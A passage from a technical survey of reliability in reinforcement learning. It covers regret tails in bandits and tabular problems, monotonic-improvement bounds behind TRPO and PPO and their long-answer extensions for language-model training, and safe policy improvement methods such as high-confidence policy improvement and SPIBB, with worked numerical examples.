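| Hardest problem | exp(−min(x/T^(1−α), T^β)) | exp(−min(x/T^(1−α), x^β)) |

Knowing the length of the run, T, can make large regret much less likely. With β = 1/4, T = 1,000,000 and x = 10,000, the formulas for a fixed problem give a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ that regret reaches x if the algorithm knows T, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if it does not. An algorithm that does not know T cannot spread its tests over the whole run, so it has made fewer of them by the time regret reaches x.

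The table also shows that the heavy tail comes from requiring logarithmic average regret on every fixed problem, including the easy ones. An algorithm can have the best possible average regret on the hardest problem, which is of order √T, and still have an exponentially light tail if β is also 1/2.

When T is known, Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve these tails with an algorithm that pulls all remaining arms in turn and permanently discards an arm when its average, plus a margin, falls below another arm's average minus the margin. For K arms, the margin after n pulls of each is the smaller of

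η₁(T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and η₂√(T^β ln T / n),

where η₁ and η₂ are constants that the designer chooses. When T is unknown, they use a version of UCB with a similar bonus that grows during the run.

Unlike the bound for UCBVI in the previous section, their bound gives useful numbers for a run of a million steps. In the two-arm example, with α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and both constants equal to 1, the chance of a regret of 20,000 or more is at most about 3 in 100 million. However, the algorithm would typically test each arm about 53,000 times before discarding the worse one, for a regret of around 5,300, or 19 times KL-UCB's average. KL-UCB with doubled exploration has an average regret of 553, and by the 1/x² rule its chance of a regret of 20,000 or more is around 10⁻¹¹. This last figure is a large-T approximation rather than a proven bound, but doubled exploration still looks like the better choice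 for a run of this length.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out that when β is above zero, a wrong variance changes only the constants in their results, but those constants can matter a great deal. If the rewards in this example had a variance of 2 instead of 1, the bound would rise from 3 in 100 million to 44%.

### From one state to many

A bandit is a special case of reinforcement learning, so an algorithm that can handle many states still has the same heavy regret tail on bandit problems if it attains the minimum logarithmic regret on them. Khodadadian and Moharrami asked whether more exploration would also lighten the tail in tabular problems with longer episodes. To their knowledge, theirs is the first work on the concentration of regret in this setting.

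They modified UCBVI, the optimistic algorithm from the previous section. Its usual bonus for an action tried n times is roughly proportional to √(ln(SAHK)/n), where S, A, H and K are again the numbers of states, actions, steps per episode and episodes. They replaced it with

(H − h − 1) √((0.5 S ln 2 + μK^α) / n),

where h is the current step, counted from zero, and the designer chooses μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1. The important change is that K^α replaces a logarithm, so the algorithm keeps testing actions that look poor for much longer.

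The bound also depends on the problem's *gap*, written gap*, which is the smallest difference in value between an optimal and a non-optimal action in any state at any step. Define a baseline regret

m = 128H³SA(0.5 S ln 2 + μK^α) / gap*.

For every x above m + H,

P(R(K) ≥ x) ≤ exp(−3(x − H − m)² / (4H(H + 1)(2H + 1)K)) + SAHK exp(−2μK^α).

The first term covers chance variation in which states the run visits and falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. The second limits the probability that the algorithm's estimates of the environment are wrong by more than the bonus allows for. Because the second term does not depend on x, the bound falls steeply until the regret x reaches order H^(3/2)K^((1+α)/2), then levels off at about exp(−K^α). In a second version, whose bonus uses the number of the current episode instead of K, the bound keeps falling past that point, but more slowly,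 like exp(−(x/H)^α).

The parameter α controls the balance between average and tail performance. A larger α lowers the level at which the first version's bound flattens, but it raises the baseline m, and the bound on expected regret grows like K^α instead of ln K. Khodadadian and Moharrami prove a similar result for optimistic Q-learning, which updates its value estimates without building a model of the environment. In their result, the baseline grows with the sixth power of H instead of the third.

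These are upper bounds, and in small problems they are very loose. In the earlier example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10-step episodes, if gap* = 0.1, α = 1/4 and μ = 1, the baseline after a million episodes is about 2.2 billion, although the regret cannot exceed 10 million. The baseline drops below the maximum possible regret only after about 1.2 billion episodes. After 10 billion episodes, however, the theorem guarantees that the probability that regret exceeds 21% of the maximum is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

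In a finite problem, the gap is positive whenever some action is not optimal, but it can be tiny. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the 1.2 billion episodes to 26 billion. The algorithm can run without being given the gap, but a developer needs it to calculate the bound before a run, and finding it exactly would require solving the problem first.

### What this means for deep networks

No theorem of this kind exists for deep networks. The proof for tabular problems relies on counts of how often the algorithm has tried each action in each state, but a walking robot whose state is described by 24 numbers may never be in exactly the same state twice. With continuous states, the gap can also shrink to zero, because a slight change in state may change which of two actions is better.

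The 1/x tail is also a poor explanation for the failures described earlier. When a bandit algorithm's assumptions are correct, the chance of a nearly total loss in a run of a million pulls is about one in a million. But about 5% of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, and nine of ten Search-R1 runs collapsed. Failures this common need other causes, such as unstable updates or mismatched probabilities, which have no counterpart in the bandit model.

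The mechanism may still carry over to GRPO, the method for training language models described earlier, in a more severe form. KL-UCB eventually returns to an arm it has abandoned because its bonus keeps growing. GRPO has no such bonus, and a model learns nothing about answers it has stopped producing. GRPO more closely resembles a bandit algorithm that tests each arm a fixed number of times and then always uses the one with the higher average. With 1,000 tests per arm in the two-arm example, that algorithm chooses the worse arm in 1.3% of runs, and longer runs do not reduce that percentage.

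With this algorithm, a developer can also choose a dangerous setting by comparing averages. A successful run of a million pulls has a regret of 100 with 1,000 tests per arm and 400 with 4,000. But the shorter test ruins about one run in 80. Once the failures are included, the true averages are about 1,370 and 400, so the longer test is better. If the developer tries each setting five times, there is a 94% chance that no run with the shorter test fails. The measured averages will then be 100 and 400, and the developer will probably pick the shorter test.

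## Updates that are guaranteed not to make the policy worse

More exploration helps a bandit algorithm recover from an unlucky start, but it does not stop a single update from ruining a good policy. Several researchers have tried to rule out such updates by guaranteeing *monotonic improvement*, which means that no update lowers the policy's performance. A run with this property could not collapse, but it could still fail because the policy might never improve.

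### What an update gains

The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected return if the program takes action a in state s and then follows its old policy, minus the expected return if it follows the old policy from s onward. GRPO's advantage is a rough estimate of the same quantity for a whole answer.

The starting point is a result from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, called the *performance difference lemma*:

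performance(new) − performance(old) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

The advantages are those of the old policy, but the states and actions come from episodes played with the new one. To see why the lemma holds, let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s. On average, A(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If we add up these terms with weights γᵗ, every V cancels except V(s₀). The sum is therefore the new policy's return minus the old policy's expected return from the same start.

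If the new policy's expected advantage over the old one is zero or more in every state, the new policy cannot perform worse. In a large problem the learner can rarely achieve this, because errors in its estimates will make the expected advantage negative in some states. The new policy's performance then depends on how often it visits those states, but all the learner's data come from the old policy. In practice, the learner averages the advantages over the states that the old policy visited, which gives a *predicted gain* that can be badly wrong.

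Suppose an episode has two steps, and in each the robot takes either a normal or a long stride. Two normal strides earn 1, one of each earns 1.1, and two long strides make the robot fall and earn 0. The old policy always takes normal strides. The new policy takes a long stride with probability α in each step. In the states the old policy visited, a long stride has an advantage of 0.1, so the predicted gain is 0.2α. The true gain is

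0.2α − 1.2α².

With α = 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.02 and the true gain is 0.008. With α = 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.1, but performance falls by 0.2. This fall can't be predicted from the old data, which contain no second stride that followed a long one. This kind of error grows with the square of α because it requires two changed actions in the same episode. A small enough change is therefore safe, and in this example any α below 1/6 improves the policy.

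### The trust-region bound

Kakade and Langford turned this idea into an algorithm called *conservative policy iteration*. It finds a second policy with a high predicted gain, then follows that policy with probability α and the old one with probability 1 − α. They proved a lower bound on the improvement, which shows how small α must be to guarantee that the mixture is no worse than the old policy. But the result is a mixture of policies, and a developer training a neural network wants a single network with new weights.

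Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies. They measure the change in one state by the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Moving a probability of 0.05 from one action to another gives a total variation of 0.05. Let α now be the largest total variation in any state, and ε the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Then

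performance(new) − performance(old) ≥ predicted gain − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)².

The right-hand side is zero for the old policy, because its predicted gain and penalty are both zero. Maximising the right-hand side therefore gives a value of at least zero, and the true change in performance is at least as large as that value. This proves monotonic improvement, provided that the algorithm uses exact advantages.

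With γ = 0.99, a common choice, (1 − γ)² is 0.0001 and the penalty is 39,600εα². Keeping the penalty below 1% of ε requires an α below √(0.01/39,600), or about 0.0005. A single update can then change an action's probability by at most 0.05 percentage points in any state, so raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 800 updates.

Larger steps can still guarantee an improvement if the predicted gain exceeds the penalty, but they can't be much larger. In any state, the expected advantage of the new policy is at most 2αε, so the total predicted gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 200αε when γ = 0.99. The penalty exceeds this amount when α is above about 0.005, so the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement for any update beyond that size. The largest possible guaranteed gain is about a quarter of ε, at α ≈ 0.0025.

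### How practical algorithms lose the guarantee

Schulman and colleagues knew that the penalty would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The set of policies within this limit is the *trust region*. They used a limit of 0.01 in all their experiments. Since the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence, α can reach 0.07, about 140 times the value calculated above. Even if the limit held in every state, the penalty could be 198ε, while the predicted gain would be at most 14ε.

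The limit also applies only to the average KL divergence over the states in TRPO's data, because enforcing a separate limit for every state was practical only on a small pole-balancing task. On that task, the stricter version learned somewhat more slowly and otherwise behaved similarly. With only the average limited, an update can still change the policy a lot in a rare state. If the robot stumbles in 1% of the states it visits, an update could change its reaction to stumbling by a KL divergence of 1, change nothing else, and still meet the limit of 0.01.

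Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a weaker guarantee for the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, a note from 2016, had already derived a bound of this type. If an update keeps the average KL divergence below d and its predicted gain is not negative, then

performance(new) − performance(old) ≥ −√(2d) · γε′ / (1 − γ)²,

where ε′ is the new policy's largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any state. This limits the loss instead of excluding it. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, one update could lose up to 1,400ε′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous unless ε′ is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that does guarantee improvement, but their practical algorithm does not use it because the steps might be too small.

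Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers use more widely because it is simpler, moves further from the theorem. For each sampled action it computes the ratio r of the new probability to the old one, and maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A),

where clip keeps r between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is often 0.2. Once a good action's ratio exceeds 1.2, the algorithm gains nothing by raising it further. If every ratio in a state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation there would be at most 0.1, or 200 times the 0.0005 from the calculation. Clipping does not ensure even that. It removes the reward for moving further but does not pull the ratio back, and updates for other actions change the same network weights and can push it further out.

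TRPO nevertheless learned to make simulated robots hop and walk, which an older method with a fixed penalty failed to do. Achiam and colleagues also report that trust-region steps usually improve the policy. But Schulman and colleagues' learning curves are averages over five runs, which can hide a drop in one of them. They ran their Atari experiments only once per game, and note that performance varied substantially between runs. Echevarrieta and colleagues conclude in their review of this work that the conditions for monotonic improvement rarely hold in practice, and that limiting the update reduces drops in performance but doesn't eliminate them.

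Algorithms that keep the original guarantee exist mainly for small problems. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that neither conservative policy iteration nor its extension, safe policy iteration, has a version that keeps the guarantee at each step when the value function is approximated, for example by a neural network.

### Why the bound grows with the square of an answer's length

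Recent work on language models, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still starts from the same theorem. According to *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), increasing the predicted gain guarantees a real improvement as long as the policy does not change too much. The allowed change depends on the length of the answer.

Language models usually train without discounting, so γ = 1 and the penalty in the original theorem is infinite. The number of tokens T takes over the role of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the reward for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and α is the largest total variation between the old and new probabilities for the next token, after any possible beginning of an answer. By the time the model reaches token t, the chance that an earlier token has changed is at most (t − 1)α. The expected advantage of the new policy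 at that token is at most 2α in size. The prediction error from token t is at most twice the product of these two numbers, and adding up all T tokens gives

error ≤ 4α²(0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)) = 2T(T − 1)α².

The length is squared in the bound because any two changed tokens can interact, and an answer with T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the bound. The same reasoning gives a bound of 4.4α² for the robot with two strides, whose highest return is 1.1. The true error is 1.2α².

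In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, which includes both the update and the training-inference mismatch. The classical bound on the error is 1,677, although no answer can earn a reward above 1.

### Tighter bounds for long answers

The classical bound is too large partly because it overestimates how often an earlier token has changed. In the example α is 0.0071, so the estimated probability, (t − 1)α, exceeds 1 after 142 tokens, which is impossible. Li and colleagues add up KL divergences instead. After t − 1 tokens, the total is at most (t − 1)d, where d is the limit per token, so the total variation between the two distributions over beginnings is at most √((t − 1)d/2). This grows only with the square root of t, so the bound on the error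 becomes (4/3)T^(3/2)d.

A second improvement uses S, the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole answers, and gives a bound of 4TαS. If most tokens barely change, S can be much smaller than an estimate based on the worst token. The table uses T = 4,096 and d = 0.0001. The rows that use KL divergence for whole answers assume that it totals 0.01, and the rows that use total variation assume α = 0.005 and S = 0.05.

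| Bound on the error | Growth with length | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, from KL divergence | T² | 1,677 |
| Classical, from total variation | T² | 839 |
| Summed KL divergence | T^(3/2) | 35 |
| Whole answers, from KL divergence | T | 8.2 |
| Whole answers, from total variation | T | 4.1 |

The best value is 409 times smaller than the classical one. Li and colleagues describe the result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of monotonic improvement for long answers, but 4.1 is still vacuous when the reward cannot exceed 1, because the theorem guarantees that an update helps only if the predicted gain is above 4.1. If α and S keep the same values, the bound drops below 1 only for answers shorter than about 1,000 tokens. If the developer knows only the limit of 0.0001 per token, the maximum length is about 380 tokens, compared with 100 for the classical bound. The new bounds are therefore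 useful for longer answers than the classical bound, but not for chains of reasoning that run to thousands of tokens.

The example also assumes much smaller divergences than the experiments allowed. Li and colleagues trained with a limit of d = 0.05 per token, so α can reach 0.16. With T and S unchanged, the best formula in the table then gives about 130. Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound that uses the average change at each position instead of the largest. If that average is 0.001, roughly the size of the ordinary disagreements in the LongCat case, the adaptive bound is about 16.

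### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues propose *Trust Region Masking* to enforce the limit. The generating program stores its probabilities for every possible next token. The training program computes its own and compares the two sets at each position. If the KL divergence exceeds d anywhere in an answer, the algorithm ignores the whole answer.

They discard whole answers because ignoring a single bad token leaves the two policies as different as before, and the later tokens still follow from it. PPO's clipping does not reliably help either. Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, so the ratio is 900. If the answer failed, PPO does not clip this ratio, and one token can dominate the update.

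However, the theorem requires the limit to hold after every beginning the model could write, not just those in the sampled answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask has nothing to remove if this condition holds, and that discarding the answers that break the limit does not make the bound apply if it fails. They therefore use the mask to check the condition and to remove the noisiest data. They recommend monitoring whether the algorithm accepts at least 70% of answers, but even one rejected answer proves that the condition fails. Even if the algorithm accepts all of 1,000 sampled answers, up to 0.3% of all answers could still break the limit, at 95% confidence.

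They also prove a guarantee without this condition:

performance(new) − performance(old) ≥ masked predicted gain − B − r − S.

The masked predicted gain counts only accepted answers, r is the share of answers rejected, and B is an upper limit on the error for accepted answers. If 30% of answers are rejected, the predicted gain must exceed 30 percentage points for the formula to guarantee any improvement. Without the condition, the known way to calculate B gives a value that grows exponentially with length. If each token's ratio may differ from 1 by about 0.1%, the factor for the first of 4,096 tokens is 59.

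The mask does better as a practical method. Li and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. PPO's clipping made training less stable. A limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence in an answer kept training stable, and so did a limit of 0.001 on the average. When the limits were doubled, neither kept training stable alone, but the two together did. The paper does not give the number of seeds, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a masked run would collapse.

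The mask also discards long answers more often, because they contain more tokens that can break the limit. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, the algorithm keeps about 90% of answers with 1,000 tokens but only 37% of those with 10,000. This could teach a model to avoid long reasoning, so Li and colleagues also propose variants that adjust for length but have weaker guarantees.

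### Blocking the few updates that do the damage

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole answer and block individual token updates instead. They argue that PPO's ratio r is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. The total variation between the old and new policies in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over all tokens the old policy might choose, but PPO uses only the sampled token's ratio.

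If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and PPO clips the update, though less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, within the usual range, though 19% of the total probability has moved. PPO therefore blocks many harmless updates to rare tokens and allows large changes to common ones.

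The DPPO method measures the change in probability directly. In its simplest version, it compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and blocks the update if they differ by more than a threshold and the update would push them further apart. It always allows updates that bring the two policies closer together. This version needs almost no extra computation, but it can miss changes in the probabilities of tokens the model did not sample.

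Qi and colleagues also prove two lower bounds on improvement. The classical bound has a penalty that grows with T². The other subtracts a penalty of 4ξD from the predicted gain, where ξ is the largest possible reward and D is the expected sum of the total variations over all tokens in an answer. This second penalty is much smaller for long answers, but the bound can never guarantee that an update helps. The average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation, so the predicted gain is at most 2ξD, which is half the penalty. The bound can limit how much worse an update makes the policy, but evidence that DPPO improves it has to come from experiments.

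The main stability test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, even with a learning rate as low as about 10⁻⁶. DPPO came close to 100%, but it collapsed when the researchers centered its trust region on the probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those from the program that generated the text.

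To find which updates were responsible, they then took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that came from a failed answer and had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. Changes larger than 0.5 made up at most 0.5% of updates. These measured changes can take training far outside the region where the theorem applies, since 0.5 is a thousand times the 0.0005 calculated above for γ = 0.99.

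In larger experiments with five model configurations, DPPO stayed stable while the competing methods often became unstable or collapsed. Five configurations provide little evidence about rare failures. Capping the importance weights made runs collapse sooner in these experiments, whereas Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that a cap prevented collapse in theirs.

The two methods reflect different views of what a trust region is for. Li and colleagues want a condition under which a theorem applies, which no token-by-token rule can provide. Qi and colleagues show that blocking about one update in 200 can make a run stable, even when it is far from meeting the conditions of any theorem. Their finding is more useful at present to a developer with one run, but it is an observation about particular models, not a guarantee.

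### Sampling error in a single run

All these bounds also rely on the gain calculated from the true advantages, but a training run has only estimates of the advantages from a limited number of episodes. This weakness would remain even if the penalties were small. Schulman and colleagues state that their theory ignores this estimation error.

Suppose a policy already takes the best action in some state, and the alternative is worse by 0.1. The learner tries each action 25 times, and the returns have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/25), or 0.28, so the worse action looks better 36% of the time. In those cases, the algorithm would predict a gain and move towards the worse action. A policy that can't be improved is the most exposed to this problem, because any gain the algorithm predicts must come from estimation error.

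Halving the step halves both the predicted gain and the error in that prediction, so a smaller step does not make the direction more reliable. Small steps help over a series of updates if each uses fresh data, because independent errors partly cancel out. This makes a long decline less likely, but it does not guarantee that any particular update improves the policy.

One remedy is to collect more data. With 2,500 trials of each action instead of 25, the worse action looks better only about once in 5,000 cases. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) argues that a learner can ensure improvement by playing enough rollouts from the states it visits, but says its method may fail if the estimates are very inaccurate. Kakade and Langford included estimation error in their original analysis, and Schulman and colleagues say the same arguments would carry over to theirs. Even with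 more data, each update has some probability of failure, and training takes many more episodes because the guaranteed steps are so small that a run needs very many of them.

Another approach is to make the algorithm more cautious when returns are noisy. The algorithm in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) adds the standard deviation of the observed returns to the predicted gain when determining whether to accept an update and how large the next one may be. But the paper proves monotonic improvement only for the deterministic version, which has no sampling error.

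For language models, the loss from an update can be bounded without using advantages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two policies' distributions over whole answers have a total variation distance of S, their performance differs by at most S. In Li and colleagues' example, the KL divergence over a whole answer is 0.01, so S is at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07. The update can therefore lower the success rate by at most about seven percentage points, even if every advantage estimate is wrong. The developer can estimate the divergence from sampled answers, because both policies' token probabilities are available, but a rare answer with a very large divergence could be missing from the sample. The bound also allows a small loss at every update, and after 15 updates these losses could add up to more than the full reward range. To prevent a slow decline, the developer has to test each new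 policy on fresh episodes, and the chance of at least one wrong verdict grows with each test.

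## Testing a new policy against the one in use

*Safe policy improvement* methods test a new policy using data recorded under the old one, because testing it in use could harm customers or patients if it is bad. The old policy is the baseline, and the developer replaces it only if the data show that the new one performs about as well or better. Some of these methods work whatever algorithm produced the new policy. If training collapsed or had an unlucky seed, the new policy should fail the test, and the baseline stays in use.

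### One candidate, one test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a required performance ρ₋ and a failure probability δ. Their algorithm guarantees that

P(it returns a policy with performance below ρ₋) ≤ δ.

It has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that has a high estimated return and seems likely to pass the test.
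3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Separate test data are necessary because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, the chance of an error could be as high as 2δ, and a search may consider thousands of candidates.

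With few episodes, the search often finds a candidate that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore limit how far the candidate can move from the baseline. The candidate follows a new policy with probability α and the baseline otherwise. With α = 0.5, if the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the candidate must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a policy to part of the training set and checking it on the rest.

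The guarantee limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, but the share of bad policies among those it accepts can be much higher than δ. Suppose developers test 1,000 candidates with δ = 0.05, and 900 are worse than required. On average, up to 45 of the 900 will pass. If 45 do, and half of the 100 good candidates also pass, 47% of the accepted policies are bad.

Thomas later extended this design to other kinds of unwanted behaviour under the name *Seldonian algorithms*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must ensure that P(g(returned policy) > 0) ≤ δ. If it can't find such a policy, it reports that it has no solution. For the algorithm above, g is ρ₋ minus the policy's performance.

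### Estimating the return of a policy that has never run

The average return in the test set measures the old policy. To estimate the new policy's performance, the algorithm uses importance sampling, the technique described earlier for correcting token probabilities. Here it multiplies the return of each episode by a weight for the whole episode:

w = [new(a₀|s₀) / old(a₀|s₀)] × [new(a₁|s₁) / old(a₁|s₁)] × …

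where new(a|s) and old(a|s) are the two policies' probabilities of taking action a in state s. For example, suppose an episode has one step, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The old policy takes each action half the time, while the new one takes A 80% of the time. Episodes with A get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Half of the recorded episodes contain A, so the weighted average return is 0.8, which is the new policy's true performance.

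The estimate is correct on average if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. But its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses them with probabilities of about 66% and 34%. The average weight stays at 1, but each step multiplies the weight's second moment (the average of w²) by about 1.1. Over 100 steps, the second moment grows to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

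An episode with 50 of each action then has a weight of 0.005, so the average of 1 depends on a few episodes with enormous weights. Estimating the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 160 episodes of ten steps, but about 1.4 million episodes of 100 steps.

Reweighting individual steps causes a related problem when the aim is to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose a fifth of the recorded episodes come from an expert who always acts safely, and in the rest each action is safe with probability 0.7. A policy that copies the overall action frequencies acts safely 76% of the time, so it completes 20 steps without a violation in only 0.4% of episodes. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) shows that the range of weights needed to correct this grows with episode length. It recommends copying only whole episodes without violations, which avoids weights but works only if the data contains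 such episodes.

### Three ways to compute the bound

The Hoeffding bound from the first section is useless for weighted returns because their range is so large. Thomas and colleagues first scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that no weighted return is negative. They then reduce any weighted return above a cap c to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true performance. If Ȳ is the capped average over n test episodes and V is the sample variance, the bound is

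L = Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Suppose the baseline's performance is 0.50, the capped average is 0.60, V = 0.5, c = 5 and δ = 0.05. With 1,000 test episodes, L is 0.496, so the developer keeps the baseline, but with 2,000 it is 0.536, so the developer adopts the new policy. The algorithm chooses c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound from the rest.

This bound is strict but often very cautious. The second option is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap that corrects for skewed data. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because these methods' assumptions are reasonable but not exactly true.

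They compared the strict bound, the t-test and the bootstrap on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, using samples of 20 to 2,000 observations and an allowed error rate of 5% (δ = 0.05). In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the strict bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% as they grew. The bootstrap stayed close to 5% throughout. On other distributions, the t-test and the bootstrap could each exceed 5%.

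### What the experiments found

In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley, the strict bound never allowed a policy change with 50 episodes. It allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 if the algorithm limited the candidate's distance from the baseline. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

Thomas and colleagues also tested a version that repeats the procedure. Each round collects new episodes with the best policy accepted so far, then proposes and tests another candidate. With the two approximate bounds and 200 episodes, the repeated version reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86 in Mountain Car, compared with about 0.6 for a single test. Better policies generate more data about good behaviour, which makes further improvements easier to confirm.

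The other two tasks were a 4×4 grid and ad targeting on a website. The ad task used real data from a Fortune 20 company, but each policy's performance was estimated from 20,000 simulated episodes. On the grid, conservative policy iteration, the algorithm from the previous section, would have needed more episodes to make a single change than the whole experiment used.

The algorithms accepted no bad policies on the grid or in the advertising task, and the error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6%. But the advertising experiment was repeated only ten times, so the true error rate there could be as high as 26%.

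Like the tabular theorems, the guarantee assumes a stationary environment. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because this assumption does not hold.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

In these experiments, ρ₋ was an estimate of the baseline's performance. If the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass the test. A stricter test would compare the lowest plausible performance of the new policy with the highest plausible performance of the baseline, but this can reject a policy that is certain to be better.

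*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at the start, then both reach the same uncertain state and take the same action. Depending on the true environment, the baseline's return is −10 or +10 and the new policy's is −9 or +11. The strict test compares the new policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in either environment.

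Their method estimates the probability of each next state from the data and limits how wrong each estimate can be. These limits define a set of plausible environments. The method then looks for the policy that maximises

the minimum, over all plausible environments, of [performance(new) − performance(baseline)].

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in the set, this policy cannot perform worse than the baseline.

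The best policy may have to be random. Suppose two environments are plausible. One change to the baseline gains 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another change gains nothing in the first and 1 in the second. Neither change guarantees a gain, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in both environments.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can always solve it exactly. Their practical algorithm assumes that the outcomes of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, which makes the problem easy to solve but weakens the guarantee. They tested it on a model of website customers and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. With little data, it improved on the baseline, while a policy optimised for the estimated environment could be much worse. The results are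 averages over 40 runs for the website model and five for the battery, so they provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

An optimiser that relies too heavily on its data tends to choose actions that only look good. Suppose 50 actions each succeed 10% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeded and so appears to succeed every time, and the optimiser will choose such an action. Microsoft Research describes these errors as blind spots that the learning algorithm exploits.

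*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a simple remedy called SPIBB. The developer chooses a threshold N. If the data contain fewer than N trials of an action in a state, the new policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. It can divide the remaining probability freely among the other actions.

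For example, suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data contain too few trials of C. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. A second version of SPIBB lets the new policy take C less often than the baseline, but never more often. This version did even better in most experiments, but the safety proof does not cover it.

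For S states and A actions, the theorem for the first version guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

true gain ≥ estimated gain − (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)).

Here V is the largest possible absolute value of the return, and the estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the environment estimated from the data. A larger N reduces the penalty but limits the new policy to changing fewer actions.

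Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in 100,000 runs, each time generating a new dataset, training a policy on it and computing the policy's performance. The 1% CVaR in these experiments is therefore the average performance over the worst 1,000 runs. They could do so many runs because the environments were small, such as a grid with 25 states.

On average, all the methods tested on this grid improved on the baseline, including ordinary reinforcement learning. But the worst 1% of runs with ordinary reinforcement learning were very poor. The two versions of SPIBB were by far the most reliable. A method that penalises rarely tried actions performed about as well as SPIBB on average but was unreliable with small datasets.

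SPIBB also avoids the exponential growth of importance weights. If the largest possible return stays the same, its penalty grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. However, the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states. Laroche and colleagues built a version for neural networks that replaces the counts with estimates of how familiar each state is. This version worked well on a navigation task but has no guarantee.

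### A safety proof that did not hold

SPIBB allows either a complete change or none, depending on whether an action's count reaches the threshold. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this rule with a budget. In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

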